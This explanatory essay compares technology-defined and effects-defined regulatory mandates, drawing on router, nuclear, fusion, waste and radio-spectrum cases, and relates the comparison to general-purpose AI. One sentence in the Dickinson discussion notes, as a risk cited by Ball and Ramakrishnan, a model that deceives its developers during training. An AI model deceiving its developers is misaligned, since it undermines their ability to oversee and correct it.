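# Defining a regulator's mandate by technology or by effects: boundary disputes, relabeling and general-purpose AI

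## What it means to define a mandate by technology or by effects

A regulator's mandate is the legal grant that sets out what the regulator may act on. Legislatures mainly define mandates by technology or by effects. A technology-defined mandate applies where a particular substance, device, process or technical measure is present, such as nuclear material or equipment that emits radio waves. An effects-defined mandate applies where a harm or wrongful result occurs, such as deception or discrimination, whatever produced it. The difference matters when products change, because a technology-based definition that fitted the old product may not fit the new one, and firms sometimes have commercial reasons to fall outside it. Legislators now face this choice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many different tasks and that companies can build into many products.

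Within eighteen months, US regulators of both kinds acted against ASUSTeK, a Taiwanese computer maker better known as ASUS, over its home routers. In July 2013 someone complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the radio spectrum, that two ASUS routers transmitted at higher power than its rules allow. Those rules bar anyone from marketing a device that emits radio energy until it is properly authorized and meets technical limits. According to the FCC's *ASUSTeK Computer Inc* (2014), a laboratory that ASUS hired then found unauthorized modifications in a number of its products, and the company admitted that some of them broke the power limits. ASUS paid $240,000 in a settlement that also covered a tablet computer.

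The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whose mandate covers unfair or deceptive business practices, had a different complaint about ASUS, which had advertised that its routers could protect computers from "any unauthorized access, hacking, and virus attacks". According to the FTC, every router came with the username "admin" and the password "admin", and in February 2014 hackers exploited flaws in the routers to reach the storage devices of more than 12,900 customers. In a settlement the agency announced in February 2016, ASUS agreed to run a security program under independent audits for 20 years.

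### Types of trigger

A jurisdictional trigger is the fact that must be present before a regulator may act. For the FCC it was the emission of radio energy, and for the FTC it was a misleading claim and poor security that exposed buyers to harm. Flawless software would not have helped ASUS against the FCC, and the FTC could have brought the same case over a wired-only router.

Some triggers are based on neither technology nor effects. An intended-use trigger depends on the purpose the seller gives the product. US law treats a substance as a drug if its seller intends it to treat disease, so changing the label on a jar of herbs can make it legally a drug without changing the contents. Entity-based regulation applies rules to a kind of company. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) compare drugs with banks to explain when this makes sense. Once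 a drug has left the factory, its maker's later actions seldom make it riskier, so the law can regulate the individual drug. A failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight, so much of banking law regulates the bank itself. They think AI developers resemble banks in this respect, and offer sample wording for a statute that would cover any developer spending more than $1 billion a year on research toward broadly capable models.

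### When a definition and its purpose come apart

Suppose a town wants quiet mornings and bans gasoline leaf blowers before nine o'clock. The ban is over-inclusive because it covers even a new gasoline model too quiet to disturb anyone. It is also under-inclusive because it allows a battery-powered blower loud enough to wake the whole street. The town could instead forbid any noise that disturbs the neighbors. That rule fits the purpose better, but it leaves a gardener working at eight o'clock unsure what is lawful, and the town's inspector would have to argue over each case.

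In *Recurring Dilemmas*, an article on law and technological change, Bennett Moses (2007) points out that lawmakers often deliberately accept a loose fit because they want a rule that people can understand and apply. A later invention then upsets a balance that was reasonable at the time.

Products can end up outside the leaf-blower ban for different reasons. It may be genuinely unclear whether the ban covers a machine that sucks up leaves and can also blow them. A dealer who sells a banned blower as a "patio dryer" is relabeling it, which changes its name or stated purpose but not the product. A manufacturer who replaces the gasoline engine with an equally loud one that burns alcohol is redesigning it, changing the product just enough to miss the legal definition while its function and risk stay much the same. A threshold can also go out of date without anyone evading the ban. The town may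 have banned only blowers with engines above 50 cubic centimeters because those were the loud ones at the time, and after ten years of ordinary engineering a smaller engine may be just as loud.

A new technology can fail to fit a law's categories without anyone trying to evade the law. When software appeared, lawyers could not tell whether it was a good or a service, and so whether the main US statute on sales of goods applied to it. Congress wrote the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 to compensate copyright owners for digital copying, which then meant digital tape. As Bennett Moses recounts, most copying later moved to the internet, where the act did not apply. She contrasts such inventions with the work of a lawyer who finds a tax loophole and rearranges a client's affairs to use it. AI laws that rely on a compute threshold, a legal line set by the number of arithmetic operations used to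 train a model, can become outdated in the same way, and developers can also avoid them by staying just below the line.

These distinctions matter because each problem needs a different remedy. Honest doubt about whether a product is covered needs a ruling. Relabeling requires a regulator with the authority to look past the label to what the product does. Redesign requires a broader definition, and an outdated threshold needs a new number. The distinctions also matter for assigning blame, because falling outside a definition does not by itself show evasion. Evidence of evasion might be a change to the product that came soon after the rule and had no purpose other than avoiding it.

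Each trigger also has a weakness. If the trigger is the seller's words, a firm can cheaply relabel its product. If it is a technical feature, the firm has to alter the product, which costs more but may defeat the rule more completely. A company can avoid a spending threshold by dividing its spending among affiliates, so Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for treating closely related companies as a group. An effects trigger is the hardest to escape by relabeling or redesign, since renaming a product doesn't change the noise it makes, but somebody has to show the effect.

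### Trigger and power

A legislature decides what brings a product under a regulator, and it decides separately what the regulator may then do. One possible power is advance approval, which requires a firm to get permission before it builds, sells or uses a product. Another is after-the-fact enforcement, which means investigating and penalizing firms once a violation or harm has occurred. Technology-defined regulators often license in advance, as the FCC does with routers, and effects-defined regulators often punish afterwards, as the FTC did with ASUS. Because of this pattern, someone who compares nuclear licensing with fraud prosecution and concludes that technology-defined mandates prevent more harm may have measured only the difference between licensing and prosecution.

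Either kind of mandate can apply before or after the conduct it covers. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "automatic telephone dialing system", which is a technical definition, but nobody needs a license to build a dialer, and liability comes after the call. Federal merger law targets an effect, forbidding deals that may substantially lessen competition, but the parties to a large merger must notify the government and wait before they close. Even the FCC needed both certification and later enforcement against ASUS, because the modifications came after certification and the agency learned of the excess power from a complaint. Ball and Ramakrishnan also treat scope and duties as separate decisions, arguing for a trigger based on the developer and leaving open how strict the duties should be.

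No mandate is purely of one type. The FCC limits transmitter power to prevent interference, which is a harm. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute applies to companies, but it identifies the relevant research partly by technique, referring to deep neural networks, so its entity trigger includes a technology definition.

Laws defined by effects also contain definitions that limit what they cover. The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids employment discrimination by any means, but it applies only to employers above a minimum size and only to discrimination based on a "disability", which the act defined as an impairment that "limits" a major life activity. Bennett Moses explains that the Supreme Court read the present tense of "limits" to exclude disabilities that a person might develop later. A healthy applicant rejected over a genetic test for a future disease therefore had, at best, a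 doubtful claim. Genetic testing had exposed a gap, meaning a risk that no regulator's trigger covers, in a ban that did not depend on any technology. Congress addressed the gap in a separate act in 2008.

### The dispute over technology-neutral law

Many legal scholars and officials favor technology neutrality, the principle that law should address the effects or functions of technologies without favoring or singling out any of them. They expect neutral law to last longer. Bennett Moses doubts that drafting alone can achieve this, and uses car brakes as an example. A law that requires anti-lock brakes favors one device. Lawmakers can replace it with a maximum stopping distance on a wet road, which treats all known brakes fairly. But a car with poor brakes that bounced harmlessly off whatever it hit would fail this test, even though it would serve the law's purpose. Lawmakers can make the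 duty more general, first requiring cars to avoid harmful collisions and eventually requiring only that human life be preserved. No invention could make such a general duty obsolete, but manufacturers could not work out from it how to build a car.

She advises legislatures to draft laws around the most general goal that still works in practice, and to let an expert agency fill in and revise the details. Neutrality then becomes a property of the whole legal system, including agencies and courts. This is persuasive up to a point, but it moves much of the difficulty from the legislature to the agency. She concedes that the agency's own mandate can go out of date. For example, a body with authority over "vehicles" can do nothing about safe travel by other means.

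The European Union has the longest experience with technology neutrality, which has guided its technology regulation since the late 1990s. Ojanen (2025), in *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation*, examined nine policy documents on the EU's AI Act, including the final text, and concluded that the act's departures from neutrality improved its scope and its prospects of lasting. The main departure was a set of provisions specifically for general-purpose AI models. Ojanen argues that these models can outgrow any purpose their makers intended and that their size and architecture directly affect their risks. He also notes that neutral drafting usually reduces legal certainty. The study relies on documents, and the act came into force only in August 2024, so its conclusion about durability is a forecast.

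Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, finds that existing definitions of "artificial intelligence" fail the most important requirements for a legal definition. He proposes that lawmakers drop the term and name the sources of the risks they want to reduce. These include technical approaches such as reinforcement learning (training a system by reward), applications such as facial recognition, and capabilities such as acting physically on the environment. A rule about reinforcement learning is narrower than a rule about AI, but it is still defined by technology, as a rule about uranium is, even though the proposal can resemble a case for effects-defined law. Such a rule can also become outdated. All the leading developers now use reinforcement learning to train their language models, so a rule that used it to single out unusual systems would now cover most of the industry.

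*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) argues that new definitions are mostly unnecessary because the general law of negligence, product liability, defamation and consumer protection already governs new technology. It also argues that special statutes are brittle and tend to protect incumbents. Dickinson gives the example of a chatbot that falsely accuses a real person of a crime. Defamation law requires publication and fault but has never required a human author, so a developer who learns of the falsehood and leaves it in place can be liable under existing doctrine. To show how special statutes protect incumbents, he cites the small platform Bluesky, which withdrew from Mississippi after the state required social media platforms to verify users' ages.

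Dickinson admits that this law is hard to apply to some AI accidents. A self-driving car may swerve to avoid an obstacle that does not exist, and nobody may be able to trace the error to a particular design decision. But he says courts have faced similar problems and have tools for them, such as liability without proof of fault, or a presumption of carelessness when an accident is of a kind that seldom happens without it.

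Dickinson's case is strongest where there is an identifiable victim and a defendant who can pay. It is weaker for harms that are very large or that nobody notices in time, and Ball and Ramakrishnan are a better guide to those. Some of the risks that concern them, such as a model that deceives its developers, may arise during training, before the model has any users to injure. They think the main task of regulation for now is to find out how serious such risks are, and lawsuits after an injury are a poor way to do that. One can also agree with Dickinson that technical definitions are brittle without agreeing that the law should wait for an injury, since a legislature can use a broad trigger for duties that apply before anyone is hurt.

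### How US courts settle boundaries

However carefully a legislature drafts a mandate, someone will dispute its limits. In *Structuring Techlaw*, Crootof and Ard (2021) distinguish three kinds of uncertainty: whether a law applies to a new technology, whether it still achieves its aims, and which institution has the authority to decide. A boundary dispute is a conflict over which regulator, if any, has authority over a product or act, and it can involve all three at once. In the United States, such disputes usually reach a court when an agency acts and a company sues, arguing that Congress never gave the agency that power.

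For forty years the agency had an advantage in these suits. Under the *Chevron* decision of 1984, if a statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any permissible reading the agency offered, even if the judge would have read it differently. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a case about a federal fisheries rule. Judges must now use their own judgment to find the best reading and may not defer to an agency merely because the text is ambiguous. The Court was especially firm about ambiguity over the scope of an agency's own power, calling it "perhaps the occasion on which abdication in favor of the agency is least appropriate".

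Judges may still learn from an agency's reading, particularly where it rests on facts within the agency's expertise. Earlier decisions that upheld particular agency actions under *Chevron* remain good law. Where Congress has given an agency discretion, for instance to define a term, a court will respect that grant, but it will decide the limits of the discretion itself and check that the agency reasoned properly within them.

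*Loper Bright* removes part of the remedy that Bennett Moses proposed in 2007. She had counted on *Chevron* to let agencies settle doubts about new technology quickly, though she noted that it gave them little help with doubts about their own jurisdiction. Her other proposal, an express grant of power to write and revise the details, is still available, so it now matters more whether an agency has that power. An agency with express authority to update a definition can change it to cover a redesigned product, but an agency relying on a vague statutory term must persuade a judge that the term already covers the product. Regulators whose mandates are defined by effects are not exempt, because a judge will also decide what a word like "unfair" means. For AI, *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, lists the end of *Chevron* among the obstacles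 to updating regulatory definitions quickly.

### Questions for each case

Five questions allow comparison between regulators as different as those for uranium and job advertisements. What triggered the regulator's jurisdiction? Who contested it, and before whom? Did firms comply, relabel, redesign or leave the market? How long after the problem became visible did a rule, ruling or settlement deal with it? Which harms did the mandate leave out?

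In the router cases, radio emission triggered the FCC's jurisdiction and deceptive security claims triggered the FTC's. ASUS accepted the FCC's jurisdiction as part of its settlement, so there was no boundary dispute to resolve. It also did not try to escape the definition. It obtained approval for some modifications and released software updates that brought other devices back to their approved power. The FCC's case took thirteen months from complaint to order, and the FTC's took two years from the intrusions to the settlement. The FCC's certification process tested the radio but not the password, and the FTC had no power to inspect the login screen before the routers went on sale.

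## Nuclear materials and machines

Nuclear law is the standard example of a technology-defined mandate. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian nuclear materials and the machines that make or use them. It took over this role in 1975 from the Atomic Energy Commission, which had also run the weapons program. The NRC's power to approve reactors in advance is unusually strong, and some proposals for an AI agency use it as a model. The NRC's jurisdiction depends on a handful of definitions that people have argued over since the 1950s.

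### What the act covers

The act names three kinds of material and two kinds of machine. A state can take over some of the licensing by agreement with the NRC, and how much depends on the category. The last column below follows *Fusion Energy Regulation in the United States* (2026), a guide from the environmental group Clean Air Task Force (CATF).

| Category | What the definition names | Example | Can a state take over licensing? |
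|---|---|---|---|
| Source material | Uranium, thorium, and ores rich enough in them | Natural uranium | Yes |
| Special nuclear material | Plutonium, and uranium enriched in the forms that split easily | Reactor fuel | Limited quantities only |
| Byproduct material | Originally, material that became radioactive when someone made or used special nuclear material | Cobalt-60 from a reactor | Yes |
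| Production facility | Equipment that can make significant special nuclear material | A plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel | No |
| Utilization facility | Equipment that can make significant use of special nuclear material | A power reactor | No |

None of these definitions includes a radiation dose. An X-ray machine can injure its operator, but it contains no nuclear material, so the act does not cover it and the states regulate its use. A drum of natural uranium gives off little radiation but still requires a license. The NRC does set dose limits that license holders must follow, but these limits are not used to determine who needs a license.

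The two machine definitions come closest to an effects test. A device counts as a utilization facility only if the NRC has determined by rule that it can use special nuclear material in a quantity significant to national defense, or in a way that affects public health and safety. The agency has never measured that effect for each machine. Its rule covers nearly every nuclear reactor, meaning a device that sustains a chain reaction. When a company designed a plant that would split uranium to make medical isotopes without a self-sustaining reaction, the rule did not cover it. In 2014 the NRC amended its definition to include that one plant, identifying it by the docket number of the license application.

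There are good reasons to regulate nuclear material itself rather than wait for injuries. An inspector can count containers of uranium before anyone is hurt. The NRC's *Draft Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule* (2026), which accompanied a rule on fusion, explains why lawsuits would protect the public poorly. An illness may appear years after an unrecorded exposure, so the company can deny causing it. After a very large accident, the company may not have enough money to pay.

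### Accelerators and radium

The act's original definition of byproduct material covered what came out of reactors. Particle accelerators can also make ordinary atoms radioactive, by firing particles at them, but the definition left out their products. A hospital could therefore inject patients with both technetium from a reactor, which federal licensing covered, and fluorine from an accelerator, which it did not.

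Radium-226 was also outside the regulator's mandate. It forms naturally as uranium decays, so it was neither source material nor the product of a reactor. Since the early twentieth century, manufacturers had painted it on watch dials and doctors had implanted it in tumors.

This gap was unintended. Congress was mainly concerned with materials that could be used to make a bomb, and states were already regulating radium and accelerators, with varying degrees of care. Hospitals bought accelerators to make useful isotopes, not because the federal rules were lighter.

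In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress closed most of the gap, when officials feared that terrorists would use ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. It expanded the definition of byproduct material to include discrete sources of radium-226 and material made radioactive by an accelerator, if they were produced for commercial, medical or research use. The change applied to existing stocks as well as new ones. Congress also let the NRC add other natural materials that pose a threat, after consulting other agencies. The expansion came 51 years after the 1954 act, and the NRC took another two years to write its rules.

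The remedy was a longer list of substances, so the new definition still leaves some radioactive material out. Radium also builds up by accident in the pipes of oil wells, sometimes in worrying concentrations. Because nobody concentrated it for use, it is not a "discrete source", and states regulate it under differing rules.

### Other agencies and the states

The act's definitions also limit what other regulators may do. In 1972 Congress required a permit to discharge any "pollutant" into the nation's waters, and its list of pollutants included "radioactive materials". The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which ran the permit program, decided that the phrase covered only materials outside the Atomic Energy Act, such as radium and accelerator products. A Colorado public interest group sued to make the EPA limit discharges from a nuclear power station and the Rocky Flats weapons plant.

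An appeals court agreed with the group that "radioactive materials" meant all of them. In *Train v. Colorado Public Interest Research Group* (1976), the Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent, relying on the law's history. A House committee had reported that the phrase excluded materials regulated under the Atomic Energy Act, and the House had voted down an amendment that would have given states some control over radioactive discharges from nuclear plants. The Court did not believe Congress would have taken exclusive control away from the nuclear regulator without clearly saying so. Judges now give more weight to a statute's words and less to committee reports, so the same case might be decided differently today.

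As a result, the EPA could act on radium in a river but not on reactor waste that was just as radioactive. The water law was closer to an effects-defined mandate, and the Court narrowed it to exclude what the technology-defined mandate covered. At Rocky Flats, which the NRC did not license, the decision left the federal agency responsible for the weapons program to control its own radioactive discharges.

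Seven years later the Court used a different test to divide power between the federal government and the states. California had banned new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a proven way to permanently dispose of high-level waste. Two utilities challenged the ban, and in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Court held that only the federal government regulates the radiation safety of nuclear plants, except for limited powers Congress has given the states. But states may still decide whether they need a plant and whether it is worth the cost. A 1959 amendment to the act preserves their power to regulate "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards".

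California said its purpose was economic. Without a disposal site, waste would accumulate, reactors might have to shut down, and customers would pay for it. The Court accepted this explanation and declined to look for a hidden motive, partly because a state could still block nuclear plants by finding that it did not need them. The same ban, with the same effects, would have been invalid if its purpose had been safety.

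A test of purpose has the same weakness as an intended-use trigger, but legislatures as well as firms can do the relabeling. Vermont tried something similar when it sought to close the Vermont Yankee reactor, and a federal appeals court struck down its laws in 2013. That court did examine motive, and it found in the record that legislators who had been advised not to discuss safety had talked about finding another word for it.

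### Fusion

Fission reactors split heavy atoms such as uranium. Fusion machines combine light ones, usually forms of hydrogen, and companies hope to sell electricity from them in the 2030s or a little earlier. In 2009 the commissioners of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asserted authority over commercial fusion wherever it could affect public health or national security, but told their staff not to spend much effort on rules until the technology was closer to commercial use. A 2019 law required the NRC to write rules for advanced reactors, including fusion, by the end of 2027.

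In January 2023 the staff gave the commissioners three options:

1. Treat fusion machines as utilization facilities, under the rules for fission reactors.
2. License the radioactive material they use and produce, under the byproduct rules that cover hospitals and industrial irradiators.
3. Start with the byproduct rules, but write criteria for moving more hazardous designs to the reactor rules.

The staff recommended the third option, which CATF calls the hybrid. In April 2023 the commissioners chose the second and instructed the staff to come back to them if a design posed hazards "sufficiently beyond those of near-term fusion technologies".

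The statute's wording favored this choice. A utilization facility must use special nuclear material, and World Nuclear News' *Tennessee becomes first US state to set up fusion regulations* (2026) notes that fusion systems do not involve any. But the byproduct category was also an imperfect fit. Since 2005 it had included accelerator products, but only those made for commercial, medical or research use. Much of the radioactivity in a fusion machine will be in its metal structure, after years of neutron bombardment, and nobody makes that radioactive metal in order to use it.

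Congress removed the doubt in the ADVANCE Act of July 2024. The act treats fusion machines as a type of particle accelerator and counts everything they make radioactive as byproduct material, whatever its purpose. It also replaced "fusion reactor" with "fusion machine" in the 2019 law.

The NRC published its proposed rule, *Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026), on February 26 and took comments until May 27. An applicant would describe the machine, safety procedures, staff training, maintenance and how radioactive material would be tracked. CATF explains that the NRC would check these programs and controls but, unlike with a fission reactor, would not independently verify the whole design. It could still attach conditions to any license. CATF expects the final rule in 2027, and the legal deadline is December 31 of that year.

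The choice of category also moved most of the regulatory work to the states. A state can never license a fission reactor, but it can license byproduct material once it has an agreement with the NRC and a program compatible with federal rules. Forty states were "Agreement States" at the end of 2025. Tennessee adopted the first state framework for fusion in June 2026, and Nuclear Newswire's *Tennessee issues commercial fusion license to Type One Energy* (2026) reported the state's first commercial fusion license in September, before the federal rule was final.

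The fusion industry wanted to avoid the reactor rules. Its trade group, the Fusion Industry Association, argued for the byproduct route and welcomed the 2023 decision. Still, the physical case for different treatment is strong. A fusion machine cannot have a runaway chain reaction. If something goes wrong, the reaction stops by itself, and the NRC does not expect the leftover heat to require an emergency cooling system, which a fission reactor needs. Developers did not alter their machines to fall outside a definition, and they did not avoid licensing, since NRC staff expect that fusion machines would need a materials license even without the new rule.

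The harder issue is the quantity of radioactive material. The NRC says Agreement States have safely regulated fusion research for more than 25 years, but those were laboratory machines. The most important radioactive material in most designs is tritium, a form of hydrogen. A large federal test machine at Princeton was allowed up to 5 grams on site. Companies have told the NRC to expect about 500 to 1,000 grams (5 to 10 million curies) in a commercial plant. Under the byproduct rules, anyone with more than 20,000 curies of unsealed tritium, or about 2 grams, must either write an emergency plan or show that an accident would expose nobody off site to more than 1 rem, roughly three years of natural background radiation. Commercial plants would hold 250 to 500 times that threshold.

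The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favors nuclear power, supports the byproduct route as "the most sensible near-term solution". In *The Fusion Framework*, the institute nevertheless lists several faults in the proposed rule. Fixed tritium limits are poorly suited to a plant that continually breeds, burns and recycles tritium. The rule would also allow waste disposal before the NRC has finished revising its general disposal rules, and would let some operators do without an emergency plan, when the institute thinks even a simple one would be better.

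Its most serious complaint is that the rule barely addresses safeguards, the checks that keep nuclear material out of weapons. The NRC answers that a fusion machine uses no nuclear material to safeguard. But fusion produces many neutrons, which can turn ordinary uranium into plutonium. The NRC acknowledges that if an operator surrounded the machine with uranium, international safeguards would apply automatically. It makes sense for the presence of uranium to trigger safeguards, provided someone is in a position to notice it.

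On balance, the decision matched the law to the risk of the machines that companies now plan to build. The staff's hybrid would have been safer for later designs because it would have set criteria in advance for moving a machine into the stricter category. The commissioners instead left it to the staff to warn of such cases later. Congress has since written the lighter category into the statute.

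### High-level waste

For fusion, officials used hazard as a reason to choose one existing category over another. The Department of Energy went further with waste from the weapons program by making hazard part of the definition.

Government plants extracted plutonium for bombs by dissolving used reactor fuel in acid, a step in what is called reprocessing. This left tens of millions of gallons of radioactive liquid and sludge in Washington State, South Carolina and Idaho. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 defines high-level waste as "highly radioactive material resulting from the reprocessing of spent nuclear fuel", including solids derived from the liquid if they contain fission products "in sufficient concentrations". For decades the Department of Energy treated almost all waste from these plants as high-level because of where it came from. High-level waste is meant for a deep underground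 repository, which the United States has not built.

In June 2019 the department announced that it would interpret the definition according to the waste's hazard. Waste from reprocessing would not count as high-level if its radioactivity was within the upper limit for ordinary low-level waste and it met the safety standards of a disposal site. Waste above that limit could also be excluded if a technical assessment showed that it did not need a deep repository. The department first applied this interpretation in 2020, to eight gallons of wastewater from South Carolina, which went to a commercial site in Texas. The Biden administration reaffirmed the interpretation in 2021.

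Supporters argued that two barrels with the same contents are equally dangerous, whichever plant they came from. The statute partly supports them, since "highly" and "sufficient concentrations" refer to hazard. Washington State and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, objected. A 2004 law supported the critics' side. In it, Congress allowed the department to reclassify some of this waste in South Carolina and Idaho after consulting the NRC, but left Washington out. Congress would have had little need to pass that law if the department already had the power everywhere.

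Much of the distrust arose because the department owns the waste, pays for the cleanup and would save a great deal of money by reclassifying it. A definition based on origin is crude, but the owner cannot change where the waste came from. A definition based on hazard depends on measurements and forecasts, so it matters who makes them. After *Loper Bright*, a judge hearing a challenge, not the department, would decide what "sufficient concentrations" means.

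### Very small reactors

At the end of 2024, Texas, Utah and the small-reactor startup Last Energy sued the NRC over its definition of a utilization facility. Florida, Louisiana, the Arizona legislature and two more startups, Deep Fission and Valar Atomics, joined in 2025. They want the court to strike down the rule that requires a license for nearly every reactor, and to declare that their own designs do not need one.

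The plaintiffs set out the history in State of Texas' *First Amended Complaint* (2025). The first Atomic Energy Act, in 1946, covered "any equipment or device capable of making use of fissionable material". In 1954 Congress replaced this with the narrower wording about significant quantities and effects on public health. The Atomic Energy Commission approved of the change and wrote in a draft statement that it was unnecessary to license "certain small reactors". But in 1956 it issued, without explanation, a rule that covered any nuclear reactor except those mainly for making plutonium or a similar material. So Texas A&M University, for example, needs a federal license for a 5-watt reactor, which could barely light a small LED bulb.

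The NRC's main defense is procedural. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, the agency says that only an appeals court can hear such a challenge and that Texas is decades late, having operated reactors under the definition since at least 1957. Camacho (2025), in *NRC lawsuit could hand states power over advanced reactors*, reports a further argument on the substance, that Congress must have assumed the NRC had authority over microreactors because it told the agency in the ADVANCE Act to deal with their licensing.

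The plaintiffs have a good case on the wording of the statute, because Congress added a limit and the 1956 rule gives it almost no effect. But the statute also leaves the determination to the NRC "by rule", which is the kind of express grant that courts still respect after *Loper Bright*. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Michael Buschbacher, accepts this, but told Camacho that Congress's permission to decide where the limit falls did not allow the NRC to ignore it altogether.

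A victory might therefore change less than the plaintiffs hope. Last Energy says its 20-megawatt reactor sits inside steel walls a foot thick and has no credible way to release radiation. That may be true, but someone has to check the design to find out, and that check is much of a license review. An exemption for reactors that cannot affect public health would save little work unless the NRC could define it by something easy to measure, such as power output or the amount of fuel. The exemption would then rest on a technical threshold, and designers would have a reason to stay just below it.

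The industry is divided over the suit. Developers with more experience of the NRC tend to oppose it, because they fear different rules in every state and a loss of public trust. They also say the agency has become faster. NuScale Power waited 41 months for its first design certificate, in 2020, and 22 months for its second, in 2025, although similarities between the designs explain part of the improvement.

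The last confirmed step in the case came on June 30, 2025, when the court extended a pause for settlement talks until September 29 of that year. Other routes have opened since then. In April the NRC (2026) proposed a faster licensing process, known as Part 57, for microreactors and other reactors of similar risk. Two of the plaintiffs have also gone ahead under a pilot program in which the Department of Energy authorizes reactors. Valar's test reactor in Utah achieved a chain reaction in June, according to Nuclear News' *Valar’s Ward 250 reaches criticality in Utah* (2026). In October the department approved the safety analysis for Last Energy's pilot reactor in Texas, which still had to pass a readiness review before it could start, as reported in World Nuclear News' *Last Energy's Texas micro-modular reactor clears safety analysis* (2026). Both companies found a different regulator without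 having to win the argument about the definition, though they still had to satisfy a government reviewer before starting their reactors.

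## Radio spectrum

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has jurisdiction over radio transmissions, which engineers can detect with an instrument. Under section 301 of the Communications Act of 1934, nobody may operate "any apparatus for the transmission of energy or communications or signals by radio" except under the act and with a license. The U.S. Congress had used the same words in the Radio Act of 1927, when stations were interfering with each other. For low-power equipment such as Wi-Fi routers, the FCC approves the model instead of licensing each user. Its authority over telephone and broadband companies comes from other parts of the act and depends on the kind of service they sell.

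The original federal licensing requirement was partly an effects test. Until 1982, a transmission that began and ended in one state needed a federal license only if its effects or interference reached beyond the state. Congress then added transmissions between any two places in the same state, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *License for radio communication or transmission of energy* (2020). The FCC no longer has to show that a local signal crossed a state border.

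### Computers

A physical trigger can cover products that people don't think of as radios. A computer's circuits give off a little radio energy as they switch on and off many thousands of times a second or more. By the late 1970s, home computers and electronic games were disturbing nearby television sets. In 1979 the FCC set emission limits for "computing devices", which it defined as digital equipment with timing signals faster than 10,000 pulses a second, whether the equipment played chess or ran a payroll.

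The FCC could do this because of a 1968 law on devices that emit enough radio energy to cause harmful interference. Before then, it could act against a person using an interfering device but could not stop the manufacturer from selling more.

Radio Shack discontinued its TRS-80 Model I computer in 1981 because it could not meet the new limits, and sold a redesigned model instead. Apple had already found a way around an older rule, which set strict limits for devices that plug into a television. From 1977 it sold the Apple II without the part needed for that connection, and a small outside company sold the part separately, so buyers still ended up with a computer connected to their television. The 1979 rules made this workaround less useful by covering the computer whether or not it was connected to a television.

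The seller's stated purpose still matters in some FCC rules. The FCC allows higher emissions from computers marketed to businesses than from those marketed for the home, where a neighbor's television may be close enough to pick up interference. That gives manufacturers a reason to call a home computer a business machine, so the looser limit excludes any device also marketed to the general public. The FCC also exempts some digital devices, such as the controls inside a dishwasher, from its specific technical standards because of where they are used. In 2026 the FCC proposed to clarify that electronics meeting its ordinary limits may operate inside the shielded body of a spacecraft, where their emissions are unlikely to cause interference.

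### Laser links

The FCC's rules define radio waves as electromagnetic waves "of frequencies arbitrarily lower than 3,000 GHz", or 3 trillion cycles a second, according to *Terms and definitions* in the eCFR, the government's online collection of regulations. The definition comes from an international treaty. As the word "arbitrarily" suggests, nothing in nature changes at that frequency, and light is the same kind of wave at a higher frequency.

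Many satellites now send data to each other by laser. Broadband Breakfast's *The Internet Is Leaving Earth* gives a typical wavelength of about 1,550 nanometers. That is a frequency of roughly 193,000 GHz, more than sixty times the limit, so these links need no frequency license. The exclusion suits the law's main purpose, because a radio signal spreads over a wide area while a laser beam hits little except its receiver. Lasers can injure eyes and dazzle pilots, but other agencies deal with those risks. New Space Economy's *FCC Regulation of Satellite Laser Communications* (2026) says the Food and Drug Administration sets safety standards for laser products and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviews outdoor lasers that might affect aircraft.

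The FCC's review of a satellite's radio license application now extends beyond radio to how the operator will avoid collisions and dispose of the satellite. Leiken (2024), in *Satellite Internet and Laser Links*, points out that a US satellite communicating only by laser could avoid this review. If it also carried no sensors for observing the Earth, its owner would only have to register the launch with the FAA and the orbit with a military tracking unit, and nobody in the federal government would examine the satellite's function or safety.

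Leiken expected such satellites to be several years away, partly because clouds block lasers between space and the ground. For now, even systems that depend on lasers carry some radio equipment. In January 2026 SpaceX applied to launch up to one million data-center satellites, according to an FCC notice (2026). In its *Consolidated Opposition* (2026) to critics of the plan, SpaceX said the satellites would communicate almost entirely by laser and use radio only as a limited backup. That backup is enough to require a license. There is little sign of evasion here, since operators have adopted lasers because they carry far more data than radio. But a company that wanted to avoid the FCC's review could do so by removing the radio equipment.

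### What else a device does

In a case about copying television programs, a federal appeals court rejected the idea that the FCC can regulate everything a product does once it contains a radio. Film studios feared that viewers would record digital broadcasts and share perfect copies online. In 2003 the FCC ordered manufacturers to make receivers built from July 2005 obey a "broadcast flag", a code in the signal that prevented a receiver from redistributing the program.

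Libraries and consumer groups sued. In *American Library Association v. FCC* (2005), the court noted that the flag affected a receiver only after the broadcast had ended. The FCC could not cite a specific provision for regulating receivers at that point, so it relied on its "ancillary" jurisdiction, an implied power to do things reasonably connected with its express duties. The judges held that the law did not let the agency regulate "receiver apparatus after a transmission is complete", InternetNews' *Court Lowers Broadcast Flag* reported. The FCC lost even though *Chevron* was still in force. A 2006 bill would have given it the missing power, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Copyright Protection of Digital Television*, but Congress did not pass it.

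The FCC relied on this case in July 2026, when it licensed a test satellite called Earendil-1. The satellite's owner, Reflect Orbital, plans to unfold a steerable mirror in orbit and direct sunlight onto chosen places at night. Astronomers warned that the light could ruin observations and damage telescopes, and more than 1,800 people wrote to the agency. According to the FCC's *Order and Authorization* (2026), the agency could regulate the radio used to steer the mirror, but not the effects of the reflected light. It added that a single satellite was unlikely to cause the harms critics feared.

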